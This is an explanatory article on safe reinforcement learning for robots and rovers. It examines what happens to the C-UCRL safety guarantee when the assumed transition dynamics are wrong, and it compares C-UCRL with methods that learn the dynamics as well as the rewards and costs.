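# Known transition dynamics with unknown rewards and costs in safe reinforcement learning on robots and rovers

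## What it means to know how a robot moves but not what is rewarding or risky

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and receives a number that scores the result. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number for risk and sets a limit on it. Roboticists need the limit because a robot can break itself or hurt somebody long before it has learned its task.

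*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into a model of how the robot moves, a measure of what it should achieve, and a set of constraints it must respect. Any of these may be partly or wholly unknown at the start. One line of theoretical work assumes that the designers supply a complete description of what each command does, so the algorithm has to learn only where the reward and the risk lie. The usual example is a rover on Mars. It is less clear when a physical machine fits that assumption, and what happens to the safety guarantee when it does not.

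### States, actions, rewards and costs

A state describes the robot's situation at one moment. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the state of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, could include its pitch, yaw and roll, its velocities and its height above the ground. An action is a command, which for the quadrotor is a set of rotor speeds held for a short fixed interval. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

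The transition kernel, P, gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that the robot will be in state s′ one step later if it takes action a in state s. It is also called the "transition dynamics", or just the "dynamics". Control engineers tend to write the dynamics as an equation for the next state with a noise term, and Brunke and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent.

Reward and cost are separate numbers attached to a state and an action. The designer wants as much reward as possible and wants the cost, which stands for risk, to stay below a limit. (Control engineers also say "cost" for whatever a controller minimises, such as fuel or tracking error. That is reward with the sign reversed, and a different thing from the cost in a safety constraint.) A problem with both numbers is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence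 Reinforcement Learning*, define it through long-run averages. J(π) is the expected reward per step if the policy runs forever, C_i(π) is the expected cost per step of kind i, and d_i is the limit on that cost:

maximise J(π) subject to C_i(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m

Designers could instead subtract the risk from the reward and maximise a single score, but a large enough reward could then outweigh any amount of risk. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for keeping reward and risk separate.

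The role of P becomes visible through the occupation measure, y(s,a), which is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The average reward is the sum of mean reward times y(s,a) over all pairs, and the average costs work the same way. Not every set of shares is physically possible, however. For every state s′ the shares must satisfy

Σ_a′ y(s′,a′) = Σ_s,a P(s′|s,a) y(s,a)

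The time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the robot arrives there. If P, the mean reward and the mean costs are all known, a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) finds the best shares without any learning, and dividing y(s,a) by the total for state s gives the policy. This formulation separates motion from value, because P appears only in the balance condition above, while reward and cost appear only in the objective and the limits. However, the computed average cost depends on both P and the costs, so an error in P makes it wrong even when every cost is right.

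### Learning without breaking the limit

When the costs are unknown, an algorithm must estimate them from visits. A confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, constructed to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. In Zheng and Ratliff's method, the interval's half-width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits roughly halve it. A cautious algorithm acts as though the true cost were at the upper end of the interval.

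Counting visits gives no information about places the robot has not been, but a Gaussian process can make predictions about them. It is a statistical model of an unknown smooth function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, with the uncertainty small near past measurements and large far from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses a Gaussian process to model safety as an unknown function of the state whose value must stay above a threshold. The prediction μ and uncertainty σ give the interval μ ± √β·σ, where β sets the degree of caution. The lower end is a pessimistic estimate of safety and the upper end an optimistic one. Because a Gaussian process makes predictions at unvisited points, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) could assess a state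 and action before the robot tried them. These predictions require safety to vary smoothly, because if it could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring spots, measurements at one would not help predict safety at the other.

The robot has no data when it takes its first step, so it still needs some prior knowledge of what is safe. Zheng and Ratliff assume a safe baseline policy, which is a cautious policy already known to satisfy the constraint when learning starts. Wachi and Sui assume a starting set of safe states and point out that the robot has no viable first action without one.

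In safe exploration, a robot learns by acting and must meet the safety constraint both during and after learning. Wendl and colleagues accept poor performance while the robot learns, but require it to meet the constraint in every episode.

### Four combinations of known and unknown

Since motion may be known or unknown, and so may reward and cost, there are four cases.

| Dynamics | Reward and cost | Everyday example | Left to learn |
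|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | A factory arm moving identical parts between two fixed trays | Nothing; computation gives the best policy |
| Known | Unknown | An inspection robot on clean, level concrete in a building it has never entered | Where the leaks are, and where the open shafts are |
| Unknown | Known | A delivery robot with a parcel of unknown weight and a fixed limit on tilt | How it moves under the load |
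| Unknown | Unknown | A robot mower on a wet, sloping lawn it has never cut | How it moves, where the grass needs cutting and where the pond is |

Wachi and Sui contrast problems where the dynamics are uncertain but the safety limits are known with problems where the reverse is true. A drone learning to hover has imperfectly known parameters, but its designers can say beforehand that a pitch of more than 50 degrees is unsafe. A robot exploring a disaster site or a planet does not know beforehand what is unsafe. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) addresses the drone's version of the problem and aims to learn an unknown function for the dynamics while taking the safety constraint function as given.

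Bıyık and colleagues address the remaining case, in which the robot has neither a known transition model nor a predefined safety function. They criticise earlier work for assuming both, which they call "quite restrictive" for a robot in an unknown environment. They count a state as safe if the robot can return from it to a state already known to be safe. Like most methods for "unknown" dynamics, theirs still needs some prior knowledge of how the robot moves. It relies on bounds, estimated in advance, on how far outcomes can differ when the robot takes similar actions from similar states.

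### Why the split looks natural, and why it may fail

A robot's maker can learn how it moves by weighing it, measuring its motors and driving it around a test yard, but can't run such tests on a site that no one has visited. Wachi and Sui write that environmental hazards are often "first detected *in situ*". A Mars rover, for example, leaves Earth without high-resolution images of its surroundings, takes close-ups after landing, and waits for operators to judge which positions are safe. Zheng and Ratliff's rover starts with known transition probabilities, P, and only the safety of each state is unknown. On this view, engineers can determine P before deployment, but the robot has to explore to learn the reward and the cost.

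P describes where the robot ends up, which depends on the ground as well as the robot. *Carpet Drift Estimation Using Differential Sensors or Visual Measurements* (Goel, Eade and colleagues, 2015), a patent held by the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, describes this problem for cleaning robots on carpet. Carpet fibres lean in one direction, so a robot can travel farther than its wheel rotations indicate when it moves with the grain, and less far when it moves against it. The error builds up over distance. The patent lists sloped floors, sand and wind as other causes of drift. A well-tested motion model can therefore be wrong once the robot is in a customer's living room.

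How a wheeled robot moves depends partly on the floor. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove one 40.3 kg robot back and forth at full speed over five indoor surfaces and timed how long its body took to reverse after its wheels had reversed. The median delay was about 0.025 seconds on carpet, 0.215 seconds on concrete, and 0.494 seconds on concrete smeared with body wash and baby oil, about twenty times the delay on carpet. The intervals between reversals varied across the surfaces, so Komarraju and colleagues do not treat the delays as a direct ranking of friction. They also note that friction is "rarely known a priori" and changes with flooring, cleaning and contamination. A robot may be able to learn some of this as it drives. A classifier told the five surfaces apart with 97.1 per cent balanced accuracy from the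 mismatch between wheel and body speed, although the body speed came partly from a motion-capture system that a working robot would not have.

An invented example shows how such a change can break the safety limit. Suppose that the strip of floor beside a staircase has cost 1 per step, all other floor has cost 0, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.05. Under the maker's model, a cleaning policy enters the strip with probability 0.02 per step and leaves it with probability 0.5 per step. The long-run share of time in the strip, which equals the average cost, is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 0.038, so the policy meets the limit. Suppose a carpet whose grain leans towards the stairs then lowers the probability of leaving to 0.2, while the policy and the costs stay the same. The share rises to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 0.091, nearly twice the limit.

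How much of P a designer can specify in advance depends on what the robot touches. The following cases test the assumption that P is known, roughly in order from the most predictable physical contact to the least. They begin with theoretical settings and a simulated rover, then move to wheels in sand, a quadrotor in flight, an arm pushing unfamiliar objects, and robots whose simulators do not match them.

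### Three meanings of "known"

Papers differ in what they mean by known dynamics. In Zheng and Ratliff's linear program, P is a table of exact transition probabilities. Wachi and Sui's formulation is stricter because each action leads to one definite next state.

A weaker claim is that the designers have a nominal model and a bound on its error. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as the sum of a part that reflects prior knowledge and an uncertain part learned from data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains that a tighter bound on the uncertain part leaves the robot more room to learn, but the bound must be wide enough to cover the motion the model misses. The bound defines a model set, meaning all the dynamics models still consistent with prior knowledge and data, and a cautious method guards against the worst of them.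 Searching the whole set for the worst case is generally intractable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the search by drawing a finite number of models and enforcing the constraints on all of them at once. They have tried this in simulation and on real robots.

In the loosest sense, knowing how a robot moves means having a simulator that its designers believe is close to reality. Many learning robots start this way. The difference between how a robot moves in simulation and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. Wendl and colleagues make the designers' belief more rigorous by taking the simulator as the nominal model and assuming a bound on the gap at every state and action, which puts the true dynamics inside a model set. The bound is still an assumption and has to be justified with measurements from the hardware.

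How near a drop a robot can safely stop depends on how accurately its motion is known. If the motion is deterministic and known exactly, the robot could plan to stop one centimetre from the edge. If a nominal model errs by at most ten centimetres per move, the robot needs a margin of at least ten centimetres, provided it can measure its position again after each move. A simulator that is only believed to be close has no known error bound, so it cannot be used to set a margin.

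### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

The constraint C_i(π) ≤ d_i limits the average cost, so low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones. If each step on hazardous ground has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy may spend an average of ten steps in every thousand there. That is reasonable for rough ground that wears out wheels, but not for the top of a staircase, where one step ends the run.

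Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven versions of the constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The most popular limits the expected total cost over an episode, much like Zheng and Ratliff's limit on average cost. Another requires the cost c(s_h,a_h) to stay at or below a threshold ξ with probability 1 at every step h, and they link this version to planetary exploration and medical treatment. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls a constraint on every step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage. Brunke and colleagues rank the guarantees by strength, with constraints that hold at every step first, constraints that hold with a stated probability second, and limits on expected total cost in the lowest class, where the method only encourages safety.

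The harm from an error in P depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to each step. Under an average limit, a small error shifts the long-run shares, as in the staircase calculation, and the excess may go unnoticed for a long time. A per-step limit requires the algorithm to predict the next state before each move, so a single bad prediction in the wrong place causes a violation.

With a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cumulative cost can also limit the probability of ever leaving the safe set. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run with time steps 0 to T and a permitted probability δ of ever leaving the safe set. Each unsafe state has cost 1 − δ/(T+1), and each safe state has cost −δ/(T+1). If the expected undiscounted sum of costs is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so the probability of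 at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still fail the cumulative one. For example, if a policy leaves the safe set with probability δ/2 and stays outside for three steps whenever it does, its expected number of unsafe steps is 1.5δ.

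## The C-UCRL algorithm, which takes the transition probabilities as given

Constrained upper confidence reinforcement learning (C-UCRL) is Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm for a robot with known transition probabilities P and unknown rewards and costs. They prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every policy the robot follows while learning meets the limit on average cost. The proof is short, so the line that depends on P is easy to find.

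Zheng and Ratliff motivate the algorithm with a Mars rover whose dynamics they describe as "known with some uncertainty", but they treat P as exact throughout the mathematics. The proceedings version, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning with Known Dynamics* (2020), replaces the rover with a generic navigating robot and has a title that is more explicit about the known dynamics, but it treats P the same way.

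### How the algorithm learns

The user supplies a baseline policy π₀, a number of steps h and a permitted failure probability δ. Learning then proceeds in episodes. In episode k the robot:

1. follows the baseline policy for h steps and records the rewards, costs and next states;
2. averages all the rewards and costs recorded so far for each state-action pair, and puts a confidence interval around each average;
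3. solves a linear program to get a new policy;
4. follows the new policy for (k−1)h steps.

The first episode consists entirely of baseline steps. Later episodes get longer but each still contain h baseline steps, so after 99 episodes the baseline accounts for 2 per cent of all steps.

The half-width of each confidence interval, called the confidence radius, is

w_k(s,a) = √( log(S·A·(m+1)·π²·t_k³ / 3δ) / (2·N_k(s,a)) )

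Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of costs, t_k the time step at which episode k starts, and N_k(s,a) the number of visits to the state-action pair (s,a) so far; π is the number 3.14, not a policy. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by w or more is at most 2·exp(−2nw²). Zheng and Ratliff choose w so that the sum of these probabilities over every pair, every reward and cost, every possible visit count and every time step is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true mean in every episode.

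The radius shrinks slowly with more visits. With three states, two actions, one cost and δ = 0.1, the radius at step 10,000 is about 0.41 for a state-action pair visited 100 times and about 0.13 for one visited 1,000 times.

C-UCRL adds the radius to both the estimated reward and the estimated cost and caps each sum at 1, which gives an optimistic reward estimate r̃_k and a pessimistic cost estimate c̃_k. A pair that the robot has never tried gets the highest possible value for both. The high reward estimate makes unfamiliar places attractive to the robot, but the high cost estimate limits how much time it may plan to spend in them.

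The linear program is the one that solves a fully known problem, with these estimates in place of the true means:

maximise Σ r̃_k(s,a) y(s,a)

subject to Σ c̃_i,k(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d_i for every cost i

As before, the shares must add up to 1 and satisfy the balance condition, which contains P.

The program's solution, the occupation measure ỹ_k, gives the new policy π̃_k. The best policy often randomizes between actions, because this lets the robot use up its cost budget exactly.

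Early on, the program may have no solution. If every radius is larger than d, every pessimistic cost is too, so any weighted average of them exceeds d. In the example above with d = 0.2, at least one pair needs about 420 visits by step 10,000 before any solution can exist. A limit of 0.02 would require at least a hundred times as many visits. Zheng and Ratliff suggest running the baseline until it satisfies the program's constraints, which guarantees a solution from then on. They leave a theoretical guarantee for the first episode to future work.

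### The safety theorem and the price in reward

Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in use at every time step satisfies C_i(π) ≤ d_i for every cost. The baseline satisfies this by assumption. For the learned policies the proof is one line, where c̄_i is the true mean cost:

C_i(π̃_k) = Σ c̄_i(s,a) ỹ_k(s,a) ≤ Σ c̃_i,k(s,a) ỹ_k(s,a) ≤ d_i

The equality expresses the policy's average cost in terms of its occupation measure. The first inequality holds because the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost whenever the confidence intervals contain the true values. The last inequality is a constraint of the linear program.

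The robot gives up some reward to stay safe. Its regret is the total reward it forgoes over T steps compared with following the best permitted policy from the start. Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with high probability, C-UCRL's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4)·√log(T/δ). The bound on average regret per step therefore falls towards zero, but only as T^(−1/4), ignoring the logarithm, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

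The exponent 3/4 follows from the schedule of episodes. After K episodes, T is about hK²/2 and the baseline has run for hK steps, which is proportional to √T. Only the baseline is sure to visit every pair, since a learned policy may avoid some. The guaranteed visits therefore grow like √T, and the confidence radii shrink like T^(−1/4). A loss of that size on each of T steps adds up to T^(3/4).

The regret theorem also has a condition on δ, and its inequality appears to be reversed. Let ρ be the smallest long-run share of time that the baseline gives to any pair. Let ξ be the baseline's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting position to stop mattering, and let φ be a constant that depends on where the robot starts. The published condition is

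δ ≤ φSAK·exp(−ρh/288ξ)

The proof relies on a guaranteed number of visits per episode, ζ = ρh − √(72ξρh·log(φSAK/δ)), and its final steps need ζ ≥ ρh/2, which requires δ ≥ φSAK·exp(−ρh/288ξ). The published condition has "≤" instead. The proof derives ζ ≤ ρh/2 from it, but a later line uses the opposite bound. The proceedings version has the same "≤" error in its Theorem 8.

The corrected condition makes more sense. It is equivalent to

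h ≥ (288ξ/ρ)·log(φSAK/δ)

which means that each baseline phase must be long enough to visit every pair many times. The published version would instead become easier to satisfy as the user asked for more certainty. The safety theorem doesn't use this condition, so the error affects only the claim about reward.

### Simulations in which the transition probabilities are correct

All the experiments are simulations. In the main one, the robot can either stay in place, with no reward or cost, or move to the next of three states. The three moves have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 and mean costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. Moving at every step would incur an average cost of 0.3 per step, above the limit of 0.2. The best permitted policy therefore moves two-thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 0.4 per step, compared with 0.6 without the limit. The baseline moves with probability 0.2.

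Zheng and Ratliff compared C-UCRL with RS-UCRL2, a version of an earlier algorithm that maximises a single score, reward minus λ times cost. RS-UCRL2 learned to move constantly at λ = 1.9, which broke the cost limit, and to stay in one state forever at λ = 2.1, which earned no reward. The behaviour changes at λ = 2 because one circuit of the three states earns 1.8 and costs 0.9, so its score, 1.8 − 0.9λ, changes sign there. Maximising this score leads to either constant movement or none, but the best permitted policy lies between them. C-UCRL converged to that policy, and its average cost stayed below 0.2 while it learned.

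The simulation ran for about 300,000 steps, far fewer than the corrected regret condition would require. The baseline spends a third of its time in each state and moves in a fifth of those steps, so ρ is 1/15. For 30 episodes and δ = 0.1, h would have to exceed 32,000 steps even if the mixing time were one step, and the whole run would take more than 15 million steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the good result is consistent with the theorem but not explained by it.

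The extended version adds a grid world, which Zheng and Ratliff call a "crude abstraction" of a rover on Mars. A vehicle travels from an origin to a destination, sometimes moving in a direction other than the one it chose. When it arrives, it receives a reward of 1 and starts again. The more rewarding route crosses steep cells, and the constraint limits how often the vehicle may enter them. The best permitted policy mixes the two routes, and C-UCRL learned that mixture from a baseline that picked between them at random. RS-UCRL2 settled on one route, so it either broke the limit or lost a lot of reward. On a larger grid, RS-UCRL2 could meet the limit with a cautious λ, but with much higher regret than C-UCRL.

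In every experiment, the linear program used the same P that generated the motion. C-UCRL knew the exact probabilities of the vehicle's sideways moves, and RS-UCRL2 received the same information. These experiments test how well C-UCRL learns rewards and costs, but not how it performs when P is wrong. Another simulation has only one state, so P cannot be wrong. The robot repeatedly chooses between two options with different rewards and costs, and C-UCRL never exceeded the permitted 75 per cent use of the riskier option.

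### Where the safety proof depends on P

The safety proof starts from the equality C_i(π̃_k) = Σ c̄_i(s,a) ỹ_k(s,a), which holds only if ỹ_k is the share of time the robot actually spends in each state-action pair. The linear program computes ỹ_k from P through the balance condition. If the robot moves according to a different kernel, P*, the same policy produces different shares, y*. The robot's average cost is then Σ c̄_i y*, but the proof bounds only Σ c̄_i ỹ_k and does not relate the two sums.

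The robot could notice the difference, since it observes the next state at every step, but C-UCRL uses that observation only to track where the robot is and which state-action pair it has visited. The set of "plausible" models in the analysis contains many possible rewards and costs but only one set of transition probabilities, P.

In preparation, Zheng and Ratliff also calculate the baseline's mixing time from P and choose h based on it. If the designers also use P to check that the baseline is safe, an error in P undermines the guarantee before learning begins.

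Giving the algorithm a best estimate of P can be unsafe when the dynamics are "known with some uncertainty". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, show that averaging over possible models can make an unsafe policy look safe. For example, a robot may have to leave a room through a gate that either always opens or never does, with equal odds. The averaged model gives each attempt a 0.5 chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying seems almost certain to get out, but there is actually a 0.5 chance that it stays in the room forever.

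Zheng and Ratliff acknowledge that their method needs P and is not straightforward to extend to unknown dynamics, because the proof relies on solving a linear program with a fixed balance condition. They suggest that other approaches may suit unknown dynamics better. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020) call advance knowledge of the transition model a "restrictive assumption" in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*. Their algorithm is one of several later ones that also learn P.

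### A route that slides more often than the model predicts

Consider an invented example in which every cost estimate is right and the robot still breaks its limit. A robot repeatedly crosses a slope by either a short route or a long one. The short route earns more, but the robot sometimes slides off it into a hazard, from which it can drive out. The long route never leads to the hazard. The hazard has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and the budget is 0.04 hazard entries per crossing. (If each crossing takes two steps, that is a limit of 0.02 per step.)

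The designers believe that the short route ends in a slide with probability 0.05. Once the robot has learned the costs, the linear program sends it along the short route on 80 per cent of its crossings, because 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is the budget. If the true probability is 0.15, the robot enters the hazard on 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 of its crossings, three times the budget.

More cost data cannot correct this, because the robot already records the right costs, 1 in the hazard and 0 everywhere else. The error is in how often the robot reaches the hazard, and per-state cost estimates don't include that information.

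More data makes the robot less safe in this example. Early on, the confidence radii add a margin to the estimated cost of each crossing, so the robot uses the short route less. If the margin is more than about 0.027 per crossing, the robot takes the short route less than 27 per cent of the time, and its true hazard rate stays within the budget. Caution about the costs happens to compensate for the error in P. As the robot visits each state more often, the margin shrinks, its use of the short route rises towards 80 per cent, and its true hazard rate exceeds the budget.

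Operators could catch the problem by comparing total cost with the linear program's prediction, a check that C-UCRL does not include. At 80 per cent use of the short route, they would expect about 4 hazard entries in 100 crossings but see about 12. If P were right, the chance of 12 or more entries would be less than one in a thousand. Because the per-state costs match their estimates, the operators could also tell that the motion model was wrong. Counting slides on the short route would show this more directly.

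Such monitoring detects a violation only after the robot has entered the hazard several times, and it is slow to detect small errors. If the true slide probability were 0.06, the hazard rate would be 0.048, still over budget, but the gap would take about 5,400 crossings to reach three standard errors.

If the designers knew only that the probability lay between 0.05 and 0.15, they could plan for 0.15. The robot would then take the short route about 27 per cent of the time and stay within budget at any value in the range, but it would give up much of the reward if the true value were 0.05.

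### How much a small transition error can change the cost

A general bound limits how far a policy's expected cost under the model P can be from its true expected cost, given the error in P. The bound is easiest to derive for discounted cost, where a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost of a policy from state s under the true dynamics P*, and V̂(s) the same quantity under P. If each step costs between 0 and 1, both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

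Let ε be the largest L1 error in the next-state probabilities. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities, so ε = 0.02 means that the model puts at most 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. Each value equals the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate costs cancel, which leaves

V − V̂ = γ(P* − P)V + γP(V − V̂)

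The first term is the effect of one wrong prediction. Each row of P* − P sums to zero, so subtracting a constant from V does not change that term. If the constant is the midpoint of V's range, what remains is at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in size, and the whole term is at most γε/(2(1−γ)). The second term is at most γ times the largest difference between V and V̂. Writing D for that largest difference,

D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²)

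This result is known as the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 99, which is almost useless because the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

Part of the problem is that the lemma overcounts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap after each step, and obtain

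D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the same numbers, this gives about 49.7 out of 100, which is much better than 99. Even so, the predicted cost can be wrong by almost half of its range when the model is 99 per cent right at every step. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound is possible from ε alone, by constructing a case that reaches it. In terms of costs, the model in that case predicts that the robot will stay on safe ground forever, when it actually has a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into a costly state that it can never leave.

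Errors in the costs matter far less than errors in the transition probabilities, P. If the motion is right but every cost is wrong by 0.02, the total is wrong by at most 0.02/(1−γ), or 2 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison for rewards and notes that the simulation lemma's transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). C-UCRL accounts for errors in the costs but assumes P is correct, even though an error of the same size in P can affect the total much more.

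C-UCRL limits a long-run average without discounting, where the error can be even larger. As γ approaches 1, the worst-case error in the average cost per step approaches 1, however small ε is, because even a tiny chance per step of falling into a trap becomes a certainty over an unlimited run. A useful bound has to include how easily the robot can move between states. *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains* (2012) cites Hunter's result that the total error in the long-run shares is at most (K − 1)ε. Here K is Kemeny's constant, not the number of episodes, and K − 1 is the average number of steps needed to reach a state picked at random according to the long-run shares. The error in average cost is at most half of (K − 1)ε. This bound is small if the robot can travel quickly between all its usual states, and it grows without limit as some of them become harder to leave.

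Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases. The worst case occurs only if the model is wrong wherever the robot spends its time, always errs in the direction that raises cost, and confuses states with very different consequences. If a rover on open, level ground stops two centimetres from where the model predicted, its future cost hardly changes. The staircase example from the introduction shows how loose the average-cost bound can be. The carpet changed the probability of leaving the strip from 0.5 to 0.2, which is an L1 error of 0.6, and K − 1 is about 1.92. Under the bound, the average cost could change by up to 0.58, but it rose by 0.052. The model was wrong only in the strip, where the robot spent just 9 per cent of its time.

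Knowing where a model is wrong is therefore more informative than knowing its largest error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma in which the error depends on the model's bias and on how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. If a rover's engineers measured its motion along the routes it will drive, they can trust the model more than the worst case suggests. They have less reason to do so when an optimiser picks the policy, because optimisers tend to favour policies for which the model is too optimistic. In the sliding example, the linear program favoured the short route partly because the model underestimated the chance of sliding. The model's error may therefore be larger for an optimised policy than for one chosen for other reasons.

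### Average safety, and hazards the robot must survive

Even with a perfect P, the theorem applies only to a policy's long-run average cost, C_i(π). Each learned policy runs for a limited time, and its actual average cost can be higher. Suppose a robot enters a patch of loose ground with probability 0.0004 per step and leaves it with probability 0.01. If the cost is the share of time spent in the patch, its long-run average is about 0.038, which meets a limit of 0.05. But a typical visit lasts 100 steps, so 1,000 steps that include one such visit have an average cost of about 0.1, twice the limit. This matters a lot if the patch drains the battery and the robot has to recharge within those 1,000 steps.

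The assumption about the baseline is more restrictive. Zheng and Ratliff require it to keep visiting every state and trying every action in each state, each with a long-run share of at least ρ > 0. These include actions that drive the robot into a hazard. The baseline is safe only in the sense that it takes such actions rarely enough to stay within the cost limit, and the robot must be able to recover each time. If a hazard is a cliff, a robot that goes over it never visits any other state again, so no baseline can satisfy the assumption.

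On a large map, the requirement also makes each baseline phase longer than any rover could drive. A grid of 100 by 100 cells with four moves has 40,000 state-action pairs, so ρ can be at most 1/40,000. Under the corrected regret condition, each baseline phase would then last more than 11 million steps times the mixing time and a logarithmic factor.

Exploration methods commonly assume that a robot can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break before exploring much. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They propose a different definition of safety, under which the robot must be able to return home with at least a chosen probability whenever its operators recall it. The definition also accounts for uncertainty in the transition probabilities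 P. Deciding whether a policy meets it is computationally intractable in general, so they solve a stricter version of the problem that guarantees safety but may rule out some safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also requires a way back for its simulated rover, which must avoid slopes too steep to climb.

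## The same learning problem when the transition probabilities are unknown

If P is unknown, the robot has to learn where its actions lead from the same steps it uses to learn their rewards and costs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that the robot can still meet its cost limit throughout learning, with a probability the user chooses. However, it needs much larger safety margins and has to wait longer before exploring than when P is known.

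The robot makes K attempts, or episodes, of H steps each. Every policy it uses must keep the expected total cost of an episode at or below τ. Each episode starts from a state drawn from the same distribution. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but nobody can return a rover stuck in a Martian crater to its landing site.

### A cost margin that covers errors in the motion model

The robot estimates each transition probability as the fraction of past visits that led to that next state. The estimates of transition probabilities, rewards and costs all get the same confidence radius:

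β(s,a) = √( log(16·S²·A·H·K/δ) / N(s,a) )

As before, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the permitted failure probability. N(s,a) counts visits to the pair (s,a) at the same step of earlier episodes, because P may change during an episode. The confidence set is a model set built from data, and it contains every kernel whose probabilities lie within β of the estimate P̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true P and the intervals for rewards and costs contain their true means.

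C-UCRL adds one radius to each estimated cost ĉ. Liu and colleagues add many more:

c̃(s,a) = ĉ(s,a) + (1 + H·S)·β(s,a)

The 1 covers the error in the cost estimate. The H·S covers the error in the motion model, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β, and arriving in the wrong state can add at most H to the cost of the rest of the episode.

This larger margin repairs the step of the safety proof that fails in C-UCRL when P is wrong. Let C(π; c, P) be the expected total cost of an episode under policy π when the costs are c and the transition probabilities are P. If the confidence intervals hold, then

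C(π; c, P) ≤ C(π; c + HSβ, P̂) ≤ C(π; c̃, P̂) ≤ τ

The first inequality replaces the unknown P with the estimate P̂ and adds HSβ to the cost of every step to compensate. The second replaces the true costs with the upper ends of their intervals. A linear program enforces the last inequality when it selects the policy, and every term in that inequality can be computed from data.

Even in a tiny problem, the margin takes many visits to shrink. Suppose there are three states, two actions, six steps per episode, a million episodes and δ = 0.1. If only the costs were uncertain, the margin on a state-action pair's cost would fall below 1, the highest cost a step can have, after 24 visits. When the motion model is uncertain as well, this takes about 8,500 visits.

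### Why learning has to start from a known safe policy

Without prior knowledge of what is safe, a robot may have no way to guarantee that it stays within the cost limit, even in its first episode. Suppose it has two actions, one with cost 1 and the other with cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected cost is either p or 1 − p, depending on which action has cost 1. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so every first policy breaks the limit in at least one case. The same problem arises if the robot knows the cost of every state but not which action leads to the hazard.

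Liu and colleagues therefore assume a baseline policy π⁰ with a known expected cost c⁰ strictly below τ, though an appendix shows how to relax the requirement that c⁰ is known. The gap τ − c⁰, written Δ here, is the baseline's margin. The robot follows the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost, computed from c̃ and P̂, falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. Policies close to the baseline then also pass the pessimistic test, so the robot can start to try them.

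The wait can be very long. In the three-state example, suppose the limit is 3 and the baseline's cost is 0.6, so the midpoint is 1.8. Even if every estimate were exactly right, the margins over the six steps would have to add up to less than 1.2, which takes at least 213,000 baseline episodes. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation of a problem of this size with the same limit and baseline cost. The algorithm never broke the limit, but it kept choosing the baseline for so long that *DOPE* calls its performance "singularly bad".

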